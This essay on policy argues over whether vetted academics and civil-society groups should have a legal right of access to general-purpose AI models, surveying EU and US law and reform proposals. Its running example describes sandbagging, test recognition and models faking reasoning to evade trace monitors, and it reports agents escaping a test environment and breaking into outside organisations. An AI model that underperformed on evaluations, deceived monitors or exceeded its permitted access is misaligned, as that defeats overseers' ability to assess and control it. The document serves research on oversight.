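# Should Independent Researchers Have a Legal Right of Access to General-Purpose AI Models?

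## What access to a model means and who can demand it

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many products. The models behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini are familiar examples. Anyone with an account can question these models, but finding out what they are capable of or how well their safeguards work often requires further access, and the developer (the company that made the model) usually decides who gets it. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States have started to limit developers' discretion over access by public authorities and hired auditors, but so far academics and civil-society groups have no comparable claim.

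Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model, under threat of a fine, and appoint outside experts to evaluate the model on its behalf. This power applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that publishes an annotated copy of the Act online. The article does not let a university or civil-society group apply for access for its own research. Some people propose a statutory access right, which would let vetted researchers study a model whether or not its developer agrees. Vetted researchers are people or organisations that a public body has approved against criteria set in law. Others would reserve compelled access for authorities, protect researchers from bans and lawsuits without giving them access, or leave the study of models to licensed auditors and private agreements.

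Suppose that a university team wants to know whether a model already on the market hides some of its abilities during evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. Developers and governments use capability tests to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a model that underperforms on them may reach the public with too few. There is some evidence that models can recognise tests. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) summarises an earlier benchmark of 1,000 transcripts on which nine leading models had to tell tests from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, scores reached 0.83 overall, and 0.95 where the transcripts showed a model carrying out tasks as an agent. A model that can recognise a test could, in principle, behave differently in one. Whether the team can find out if this model does so depends on how much of its inner workings they can examine.

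### Depths of access

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence on what each depth of access makes possible. It describes a contest held at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, with the research group FAR.AI and the developer Anthropic. One group prepared five models. It trained only two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and gave some models odd habits to make those two harder to identify. A second group then had to pick out the two.

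Black-box access is the ability only to send a model inputs and read its outputs. The university team already has this for the price of a subscription. It can set the same problems twice, once presented as an exam and once as ordinary work, and see whether the score drops. A drop would be informative, but finding none would not be, because a model can underperform consistently. Taylor and colleagues found that none of the black-box methods tried could detect sandbagging models that had learned to copy a weaker model's answers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a commercial product's guardrails can mask what the underlying model can do, and that query limits may leave a researcher with too few answers for a statistically sound result.

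The next kind of access is to reasoning traces, the working that many models write out before they answer. A developer may show customers only a summary of it, or none. With the raw text, the team could look for passages in which the model remarks that a prompt looks like a test, or deliberately settles on a wrong answer. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model said it suspected a test so often that the results were unreliable. The absence of such remarks proves much less. *EvalDetectBench* treats stated awareness as a lower bound, since models without a reasoning mode mention it less than 1% of the time and do not obviously behave as if unaware. Traces can also mislead. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites an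 experiment in which leading models made up false reasoning to hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor reading their traces, and succeeded 16 to 36% of the time.

Fine-tuning means training the model a little further on examples the researcher supplies. It may be the most valuable level of access for this team. The team would measure the model's score on a test, train it on a correct answer to one question from that test, and measure again. In the contest, a single demonstration restored full performance in every sandbagging model. Training on other tests did not work, so the team would need to suspect a particular ability before it could uncover it. Honest models sometimes improved too, so a jump in the score does not prove that a model was hiding an ability. Even with fine-tuning, the investigators classified only two of the five models correctly. Some developers sell a form of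 fine-tuning to ordinary customers, but a filter on the training data could block the examples the team needs.

A version without safeguards also helps the team interpret a low score. If the team asks a model to plan a cyberattack and gets a feeble answer, the model may be unable to do better, it may have been trained to refuse, or it may be giving a weaker answer than it could. Developers often keep a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse, and they can switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. With both, the team could rule out refusal and filtering as explanations for the score. Charnock and colleagues add that this gives evaluators a better idea of the upper limit of a model's dangerous abilities.

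White-box access lets researchers work with a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, and its activations, the intermediate values it computes as it processes an input. The team could train a probe, a simple classifier that reads activations and estimates whether the model is treating a prompt as a test. It could also add random noise to the weights, which sometimes makes a sandbagging model score better because the noise disrupts the underperformance but leaves part of the ability intact. A developer can provide white-box access without handing over a copy of the model by letting researchers run such analyses through an interface while the weights stay on its own servers.

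Still, a model's internals are hard to read even with white-box access. In the contest, probes did better than black-box methods, but the odd habits that the first group had planted, such as a fondness for double negatives, set off false alarms. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, and before they could use fine-tuning, the investigators had classified only one model in five correctly and had accused all three honest ones. More recently, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested ten probes and two other families of methods on a model with a built-in marker that tracks whether it has recognised a prompt as an evaluation, so the researchers could check the results. All the methods were unreliable, even in this simplified setting. These experiments do not show that white-box access is useless for the team's question, but they do show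 that access alone would not answer it. Both also used models that researchers had altered on purpose, which may be easier or harder to catch than one that picked up the behaviour by accident.

The last level of access is to internal records, which concern the company more than the model. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that auditors should have access to training processes, governance records and interviews with staff, among other things. Records would let the team look for a cause of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer could instil it by mistake, for example through a botched attempt to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, and training records would show whether anyone had made such an attempt. The team could also compare its scores with the developer's own test results and investigate if the developer's were much higher.

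The labels for these depths of access are not standard. Charnock and colleagues count access to reasoning traces and to versions without safeguards as black-box, and call fine-tuning "grey-box", so an evaluator who reports black-box access may have had much more than a customer gets. The time evaluators get also varies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats 20 business days as the minimum for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before its release. A team studying a model already on sale has no release deadline, but it needs the same version to stay available long enough for someone else to repeat the work.

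### Five legal arrangements

An authority can have extensive power to inspect a model. Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, detailed rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026, allows it to ask for source code, weights and hosting infrastructure, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The university team could get this access only as an appointed expert, an outside specialist whom the authority chooses to evaluate a model on its behalf. It could apply through a public call for experts. If chosen, it would carry out the Commission's evaluation under a duty of confidentiality, and would learn whether the model hides abilities only if the Commission also wanted to know.

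Under a statutory access right, the team would start from its own research question. A public body would check the team against the legal criteria, and the developer would then have to provide access even if it disliked the project. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) creates a right of this kind for data held by very large online platforms and search engines, but neither the EU nor the US has one for AI models. The benefit to the team would depend almost entirely on the depth of access the statute required. A right to black-box access would add little to what the team can buy today, but a right to fine-tune would let it run the single-demonstration test.

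A safe harbor is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith researchers from account bans and lawsuits. Good-faith research means testing that aims to find and report flaws and takes care to avoid harm. The protection matters to this team because checking for hidden dangerous abilities involves repeatedly asking the model for dangerous things, which will make the team's account look like a misuser's to the developer. With a safe harbor, the team could do this without losing its account, but it would get no traces, weights or records that the developer does not already offer. Brundage and colleagues recommend targeted safe harbors for safety research and auditing, provided auditors follow established good practice.

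The developer hires and usually pays a licensed auditor, while the government decides who may hold a licence. US bills of 2026 call such auditors independent verification organizations (IVOs). An auditor might well see more than any academic, including internal records. But an audit has a set purpose, typically to check whether the company follows its own safety policies or meets a legal standard. The university team would have to obtain a licence and find a client, or work as a subcontractor to a firm that had both. It could pursue its question about sandbagging only if the audit's scope included it.

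That leaves access by contract, which is how outsiders mostly get deep access now. A contract can cover any depth of access the parties agree on, so a willing developer could quickly give the team everything described above. It could also decline, or offer only ten days of access and require a right to review the paper. Brundage and colleagues describe these agreements as bespoke, with terms the public rarely sees, and say that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A contract may also count against an expert later, because the Commission must consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months when it assesses whether the expert is independent.

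### Who can compel access in December 2026

The US federal government relies on companies' consent for access to their models. The executive order on AI and cybersecurity that President Trump signed in June does not compel companies to share information about their latest models (Axios, *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, 2026). It keeps a voluntary window for early government access and explicitly forbids interpreting the order as a licensing requirement (The Washington Times, 2026). A second order followed in September, together with an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have since agreed to hire external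 auditors by 31 December. These pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026).

The government may have more practical leverage than this suggests. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach. It also counts three serious federal bills on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on IVOs, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies, but none of the three is law.

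California, New York and Illinois have passed state laws on frontier models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Only Illinois requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and that requirement starts in 2028. Large developers must then give their auditors all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, but may set security and confidentiality rules. Subpoenas and court-ordered disclosure can reach a developer's files in a particular case, but they do not give anyone a standing power to examine a model.

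| Jurisdiction | Who can compel access under its AI laws | What the access covers | Opening for an outside research team |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The Commission, using its own staff or experts it appoints | The model, including source code, weights and hosting infrastructure | Appointment as an expert, if the Commission selects the team |
| US, federal | No one under an AI-specific statute | Whatever developers volunteer | A contract with the developer |
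| Illinois | No outside auditor yet; from 1 January 2028 at the earliest, an auditor the developer hires | Materials reasonably necessary to audit compliance with the developer's safety framework | Work for the hired auditor |
| California and New York | No outside auditor | No audit access; the laws centre on disclosure and incident reporting | Reading what developers publish |

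## The case for reserving compelled access to public authorities

A law that compels access makes a company open its most valuable and possibly most dangerous product to people it did not choose. One view is that only public authorities should be able to compel access, whether they use their own staff or experts they appoint. Academics and civil-society groups could still buy or negotiate access but not demand it. In the US, the SAFE AI Act would also rely on government evaluators.

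Reserving compelled access to public authorities is appealing largely because they are accountable. An authority answers to a legislature for how it uses its powers, and a developer can challenge its decisions in court. Neither a legislature nor a court oversees a university research group's choice of projects. EU law also requires the European Commission to state its legal basis, purpose and reasons when it requests access to a model, and to hear the developer before imposing a fine. Under the detailed rules that the Commission adopted in July 2026, the developer gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings.

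An authority can also act on what it finds. If the university team discovered that a model was hiding dangerous abilities, it could publish the result and warn the developer, which might do nothing. The Commission could order the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In urgent cases of apparent infringement, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

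Deep access also produces dangerous information. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, warn that tests exposing a model's flaws may show others how to misuse it, for example in cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons, and that sensitive results could end up in the training data of later models. They recommend security clearances for anyone conducting grey-box or white-box audits of highly capable models. Authorities already work under secrecy rules and can limit such material to a very small group. The EU's scientific panel of independent experts can request a developer's documents, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) restricts access to the panel member leading the task and the contributors, of whom there are normally two.

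A research right could copy some of these protections. A public body could vet applicants, require confidentiality and limit how many researchers get access, and researchers could report urgent findings to the regulator. But each additional team that holds a copy of a model's weights creates another way for the weights to leak. The case for reserving access to public authorities is therefore strongest for copies of the weights, and probably weaker for reasoning traces or for fine-tuning on the developer's own servers.

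### Evidence from other high-risk industries

Long before AI models, governments had to decide who should inspect aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. Stein and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the US and one in the EU. They divided each audit into three tasks (developing the method, collecting evidence and judging it) and recorded who does each one. In aviation safety, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies only check the auditors.

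Across the nine cases, public bodies tended to do more in industries where an accident could badly harm third parties, the risks are poorly understood, checking a company's claims is expensive, and audits expose sensitive information. The study calls these industries critical. Public bodies also did more where a few companies dominated the market, perhaps because even a slow public body can handle a small number of audits.

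Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a procedure for deciding who should audit. If an audit is critical, the government gives it to a public body or to experts that body appoints. For less critical work, efficiency matters more, so private firms can do it if there are many audits and little sensitive information. The government then picks auditors whose independence, skills and resources suit the work. For AI, this suggests that public bodies and their appointees should run grey-box and white-box tests of critical risks. Private auditors under public oversight could handle audits of company governance, most security audits and standard black-box benchmarks. The division need not be permanent. In aviation and several other industries, regulators learned enough from direct access to write standard guidelines, and private auditors later took over some of the work.

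The comparison is useful for showing who audits, but the study did not measure whether any regime was effective. Its recommendations depend on the assumption that oversight works best when the auditor's characteristics match the conditions of the industry. Some of its measurements are also rough. It estimates public concern from the number of Google News results and the rarity of auditors' skills from salaries.

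AI's place in the comparison is also unclear. The study averages criticality with its other factors to score each field from 1 to 3. Nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66, aviation 2.43, and accounting and radio devices 1.43 each. Advanced AI gets a range of 1.7 to 2.86, which starts below cybersecurity for power grids and ends above nuclear cybersecurity. These estimates date from 2024, and AI agents have since broken into outside organisations, which makes the low end harder to defend.

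Even if AI is as critical as nuclear power, the study does not support excluding academics. It counts academics and civil society among the most independent auditors, and it advises regulators to guarantee access for researchers as well as for public bodies. Its main comparison leaves out academics and civil society because it focuses on audits required by regulation, and a footnote adds that including them in the publicly appointed category would not change the results much. One of the study's cases also shows that regulator involvement and researcher access can coexist. Large online platforms are among the four industries where the regulator takes part in all three audit tasks, and the EU lets vetted researchers demand data from them.

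### How the EU would evaluate a model

Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, evaluate a model on two grounds. It can check whether a developer is complying with the Act, but only if the information it has gathered through formal requests is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers from the most capable models, for instance to public health or safety. The university team's question about sandbagging could fit the second ground if the hidden abilities were dangerous enough, but a question of purely scientific interest would fit neither.

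Before it examines a model, the AI Office must consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal tests and safeguards. If the Office still needs to examine the model, the Commission issues a decision requesting access.

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which took effect on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), sets out the details. The decision must specify which technical means, tools and components the developer has to provide, and by when. These can include weights, source code, hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running. The Commission can also require employee-level access if it is appropriate to the aims of the evaluation.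 It can set minimum speeds too, so that a developer cannot provide a connection too slow for thousands of test runs.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off any logging that could track the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Ordinary customers do not have this privacy. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026), written for the Future of Life Institute, supports this power because a developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behaviour to them, which would be a serious problem for a team studying sandbagging.

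If the Commission appoints experts, it normally selects them through a public call that sets out the criteria, and it can keep a list of suitable experts for later evaluations. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or use a procedure under the EU's general financial rules. Organisations seem eligible as well as individuals, since the independence test covers an expert's ownership and governance.

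That test requires the Commission to consider whether an expert shares ownership, governance, management, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has carried out evaluations for the Commission before. Like the 12-month check on contracts, these are factors to weigh, so a contract from eight months earlier would not automatically disqualify someone. Other EU agencies are stricter. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency bars experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the past three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority requires experts to declare interests from the past five years. Uuk adds that the draft's focus on formal contracts could miss research funding, computing access and seats on advisory boards. The final text has the same focus.

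A developer can object to an expert by submitting "reasoned observations" that the expert lacks the competence or independence the Act requires, but the Commission may end the appointment on these grounds only if the observations "manifestly and unequivocally" prove the claim. A developer negotiating a private contract, by contrast, can refuse to work with someone it considers hostile.

### How an academic can take part

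The most influential route for an academic is the scientific panel. The Commission invited applications in June 2025 and appointed 60 experts a year later, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Most work in academia. Sixty is the legal maximum, so a newcomer must wait for a vacancy or the next two-year term. At least four-fifths of members must be nationals of an EU country or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, which leaves at most 12 seats for everyone else.

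Panel members can begin preparing a "qualified alert" on their own initiative. This is a formal warning that Article 90 lets the panel send to the AI Office if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page. A member of the university team who sat on the panel and suspected sandbagging would need a majority, or 31 votes, to issue the alert. The AI Office would then have two weeks to decide whether to act or close the matter. The member leading a panel task could see the developer's documents only if a third of the panel, or 20 members, supported the request and the AI Office agreed that it was necessary and proportionate.

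An alert also needs supporting evidence, and a panel member may have no better access to the model than any other customer. Black-box tests can miss sandbagging, so the panel might need an evaluation to get the evidence required to trigger one. A leak, a whistleblower or an incident could provide that evidence instead, but a scientist with only a well-founded suspicion might struggle to persuade 30 colleagues.

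An academic who is not on the panel can still become an appointed expert through a public call, but the Commission would choose the model, the question and the timing. An expert who noticed something interesting but unrelated to the evaluation would have no right to pursue it.

Publication is just as uncertain. Regulation 2026/1755 binds appointed experts to confidentiality and gives them no right to publish their findings. The panel's opinions and recommendations appear on a public website, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. But if an expert's results stay in the Commission's files, other scientists cannot criticize them or repeat the tests.

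### What the Future of Life Institute wanted changed

The Future of Life Institute supported the broad access powers when the Commission consulted on a draft in spring 2026. Uuk wrote its feedback, which made seven recommendations. The final regulation adopted few of them.

| The institute's request | The final regulation |
|---|---|
| Public declarations of interest from appointed experts | Requires a declaration, but does not state that it must be public |
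| Automatic exclusion for recent conflicts of interest, from August 2028 | Leaves the Commission to weigh past ties |
| A 12-month bar on joining a developer after an appointment | No such bar |
| A duty to dismiss experts who lose their independence | A power to dismiss them, but no duty |
| Interim measures that explicitly cover models already on sale and remain available during proceedings | No explicit mention of models on sale; measures only before proceedings open |
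| Confidentiality for the identity of companies that complain | No specific protection |
| A procedure and maximum for periodic penalty payments | Time limits for enforcing them, but no procedure or maximum |
| Published summaries of evaluation findings | No provision |
| A formal channel for evidence from civil society and researchers | No provision |
| Evaluation periods that reflect a model's complexity and risk | No rule on length |
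| Access to versions of a model without safeguards | No explicit mention, though employee-level access may cover them |

The institute wanted to delay the strict rules on past ties until August 2028 because there are still few qualified evaluators, and many of them work for developers. This is a problem for a system that relies on appointed experts. Strict rules would exclude many of the people who know the models best, while loose rules would weaken the claim that authorities are more independent than private auditors.

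The missing summaries are a bigger weakness in the case for authorities. Uuk argues that without published findings, the European Parliament, the media and civil society will struggle to oversee how the Commission enforces the Act. If so, the Commission is less accountable in practice than on paper, since a legislature cannot judge an evaluation it knows nothing about. The Commission could fix this without new legislation, because the regulation protects confidential information but does not forbid publishing a summary that omits it.

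Outsiders do have some ways to be heard. Three panel members can ask for a public hearing with stakeholders, and the AI Office has launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, as Mätzler describes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk requested something stronger. EU competition law lets interested third parties submit observations during a case, and the institute wanted researchers and civil-society groups to be able to do the same when the Commission investigates a developer.

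### Whether the Commission has used the power

By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a request for access to a model under Article 92. It could have made one privately, since the rules do not require an announcement, but all its known steps have been milder.

On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers in the EU, reports that those with the most advanced models received extra questions about their duties on systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests as the first use of the new powers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

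Two incidents over the summer put more pressure on the Commission. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September a spokesperson said the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, recall them (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). The AI Office asked both companies for information after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. The Bot Mutiny article also notes that legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. On 9 October the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*).

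This gradual approach is partly deliberate. The European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for when talking is not enough. The law also encourages this approach, because the AI Office can evaluate a model for compliance only after information requests have fallen short. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will not use its strongest power. Still, nobody outside the Commission can yet point to an evaluation in which it compelled access, found a problem and made a developer fix it.

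The AI Office is meanwhile considering a larger role for outsiders. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, published on 27 November, invites proposals on "embedded evaluations", in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a developer's models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. A workshop in January 2027 will discuss who should qualify, what they should be able to publish, and when a developer may redact or delay their reports. The call does not propose letting researchers demand such access.

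## The case for a legal access right for vetted academics and civil-society groups

Whether the Commission examines a model itself or appoints an expert to do it, the Commission decides what the evaluation is about. Supporters of a statutory access right want researchers to decide. Their argument has four premises:

1. Developers choose who studies their models, and can avoid people who might embarrass them.
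2. Authorities check whether companies follow the rules, and do not pursue open scientific questions.
3. Science needs people with no stake in a result to be able to repeat the work.
4. Only a law can make access independent of the developer's goodwill.

### Do developers choose who studies them?

There is good evidence that developers can turn away research projects they find awkward. *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), a study supported by the Mozilla Foundation, examined six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It describes developers as gatekeepers who can favour research that suits their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. Some let outsiders test models before release, but mostly on risks that the developer already considered important. The study draws on documents and interviews, so it does not show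 how often developers turn projects away.

The investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face is a more recent example. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could look into seven questions agreed in advance, could not query the main model involved, and had to let OpenAI redact any non-public information from their report. Their access was this limited even though the incident had harmed another company.

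Companies still control researchers' access to their AI models, despite better technology for protecting sensitive information. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) argues that privacy, security and intellectual property are no longer conclusive reasons to refuse access, because mature tools now protect all three. But in the deployments it describes, which use a system from the organisation OpenMined, the model's owner could still approve or reject every research question.

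If companies tend to approve the questions they are comfortable with, published research will give a skewed picture of their models even when every study is honest. This argument does not depend on bad motives, and a developer that rejects a project may simply lack the staff to support it.

### Do authorities leave open questions alone?

Regulators tend to ask narrower questions than scientists. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes assessments that test whether a system meets a standard from outside audits that look for harm, including harm that no standard covers yet.

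*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) regularly tested facial recognition software but did not measure differences between demographic groups until an outside audit called Gender Shades drew attention to them. NIST therefore missed for years that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

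But some public bodies do pursue open questions. The sandbagging contest at the UK AI Security Institute was clearly scientific research. Article 92 also lets the AI Office investigate systemic risks, which is a broader task than checking compliance. The premise is fair for enforcement agencies but too sweeping for governments in general. The institute's weakness is that it depends on companies to cooperate voluntarily, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

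### Does the work need repeating by people with no stake?

Meta's study of its platforms in the 2020 US election, conducted with about two dozen prominent researchers, shows what can go wrong without independent replication. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Pierri, Araujo et al., 2025) cites a later analysis which found that the study made the platforms look better at curbing misinformation than they normally were, because it did not reveal temporary changes Meta had made to its algorithms around the election. One of the paper's co-authors also worked on that analysis, so this account is not entirely neutral. The project's official observer called the arrangement "independence by permission" and concluded that laws enabling independent research were indispensable.

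Academics also have a stake in the results, because they need publishable findings, and a researcher who tries enough measures will probably find one on which a model looks harmful. Hartmann and colleagues reply that other researchers could quickly check such a claim. Those researchers would also need access, so a right that admitted only one team per model would undermine this defence.

To replicate a study, a second team also needs the same model that the first team used. Harrington and Vermeulen found that most developers disclosed too little about changes to their models, including changes to filters, for outsiders to reproduce earlier research. A statute that granted access but let the developer retire or alter the model halfway through a project would do little to help replication.

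### Would only a law be enough?

Voluntary access can disappear at short notice. Twitter and Reddit raised the price of the data interfaces that researchers used. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, abandoned an audit of Instagram after threats from Facebook. AI developers could change their terms just as easily.

Developers could also commit themselves more firmly without a law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that developers publish explicit permission to test their models and promise not to retaliate against people who find flaws. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) cites a Stanford University proposal for an independent board that would review requests for deeper access. A developer that signed a long contract with such a board would give up control over who got access. In principle, then, a law is not the only way to take that decision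 away from developers. But the contract would be voluntary, and a company with something to hide would have the least reason to sign.

A legal access right can override a developer's refusal, which no voluntary scheme can do, but not another government's restrictions. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls under which Anthropic needed a licence to offer its two most advanced models to foreigners. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from domestic ones at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. A European access right would have done little to help researchers during those weeks.

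### What the main proposals ask for

Hartmann and colleagues make the most detailed case for changing EU law. They propose adding a research right like the DSA's to the AI Act, with two tiers of access. Researchers could get black-box access without formal approval, and vetted researchers would get deeper access. Academics, NGOs and investigative journalists could all qualify for vetting.

For the lower tier, they suggest a legal right to scrape (automatically collect) a system's outputs. They think forcing companies to provide an interface could work better, but worry that unvetted people might use it to get the product for free. They also want legal immunity for researchers, NGOs and journalists who audit in good faith, report their findings accurately and follow established standards. This last condition fits awkwardly with the rest of their argument, because the immunity would give the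 least protection to people who question standards or study new technology before any standards exist, and that work is part of why they value outsiders.

The proposal also offers shallower access than the university team would need to investigate sandbagging. Hartmann and colleagues consider full white-box access unsuitable for most outside audits because of risks to security, privacy and trade secrets. Their amendments focus on "high-risk" systems, which the AI Act defines largely by sensitive uses such as law enforcement and border control. A legislature would have to extend the right to general-purpose models and include fine-tuning before the team could run its most useful test.

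Raji and colleagues compared 13 audit schemes in other industries, covering subjects from nursing homes to children's toys, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to see confidential information. They consider the lack of such access the biggest weakness in AI auditing. Their model for fixing it is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the accounting fraud at Enron to supervise the auditors of public companies. A similar board for AI could vet auditors, discipline those who broke the rules, and arrange "mediated access", in which an auditor works through a controlled interface. Public-interest groups, law firms and journalists could seek accreditation. They deliberately take no position on whether to do this by legislation or self-regulation, so their paper supports many features of an access right without calling for one.

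Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, do ask policymakers to mandate access. They set out six requirements for outside scrutiny under the acronym ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude, proportionality to risk, independence, resources and expertise. To qualify, applicants would be accredited or vetted for their expertise, their independence and whether they can be trusted not to leak dangerous information. They would get much deeper access than under Hartmann's proposal, including fine-tuning, versions without safeguards, older models and internal activations. That would cover nearly all of the sandbagging team's tests. The paper also calls for at least six months of outside testing before a frontier model's release, whereas the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

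But ASPIRE's "external scrutinizers" include government agencies and private companies as well as academics and non-profits. A legislature could therefore follow the recommendation by admitting only government evaluators or licensed auditors.

The two papers also differ on how outsiders should work. Raji and colleagues want precise audits that replace "Is there bias?" with a question such as whether an advertising platform violates a particular provision of housing law. Anderljung and colleagues think of outsiders more as scientists, who should look for unknown abilities and try to break the model. They warn that companies can game fixed tests, as Volkswagen did when it designed cars to meet emissions limits only during regulators' tests. The case for a researchers' right depends on this second view, since licensed auditors can already do narrowly defined checks. Still, a public body cannot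 assess a proposal that has no clear question, so a statute could reasonably require a precise research plan without requiring the plan to test compliance with a law.

### Which later proposals want a statute?

Pierri and colleagues would extend the DSA's existing right of access to data instead of creating a new right. They argue that large language models such as ChatGPT meet all the DSA's criteria, because millions of people in the EU use them and they could, for example, influence elections. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that the DSA might already cover models that large platforms build into their products. AlgorithmWatch and another non-profit, AI Forensics, have used the DSA to ask Microsoft for data on how the public uses Copilot. Such data would help researchers study a chatbot's effects on its users, but the right probably would not cover fine-tuning a model or reading its activations.

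*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* comes closer to proposing a general right, because it calls for legal backing for projects that a model's owner might want to decline. One example it gives is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a US bill that would require social media companies to share internal information with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted.

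Harrington and Vermeulen mostly want industry to improve its practices. Seven of their eight recommendations are for industry, including cheaper access for researchers and faster appeals when a developer suspends an account. In the eighth, they ask policymakers to create an access programme with an independent intermediary, and they expect their more ambitious goals to need policy intervention.

Several likely supporters of a researchers' right of access have recently asked for other things. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, called for a UK regulator with the power to compel access for testing, MLex reports. This would strengthen the regulator without giving academics a right of their own. In April, 35 organisations and researchers urged the AI Office to set up the Advisory Forum, which they describe as civil society's only formal channel under the AI Act,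 according to ECNL's *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026). A seat on the forum would let a group give advice but not test a model. RUSI's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* proposes shared security standards, such as giving outsiders only the access they need, for a limited time. These standards would make an access right safer, but they would work equally well under voluntary agreements.

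Some of these groups may find it difficult to campaign for access to models while they are defending existing disclosure rules. In *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch objects to recent changes to the AI Act that let companies put less information in a public database when they classify their own systems as not high-risk.

| | Hartmann and colleagues | Raji and colleagues | Anderljung and colleagues | Pierri and colleagues |
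|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it ask for a law? | Yes, through changes to the AI Act | Takes no position | Yes, a mandate for access | Yes, by applying the DSA to language models |
| Who qualifies? | Any researcher for black-box access; vetted academics, NGOs and journalists for more | Accredited auditors, including public-interest groups, law firms and journalists | Outsiders with the right expertise, independence and trustworthiness | Researchers vetted under the DSA |
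| Who decides? | No vetting for the lower tier; no named body for the upper tier | An oversight board or accreditation body | An accreditation or vetting process | National DSA regulators |
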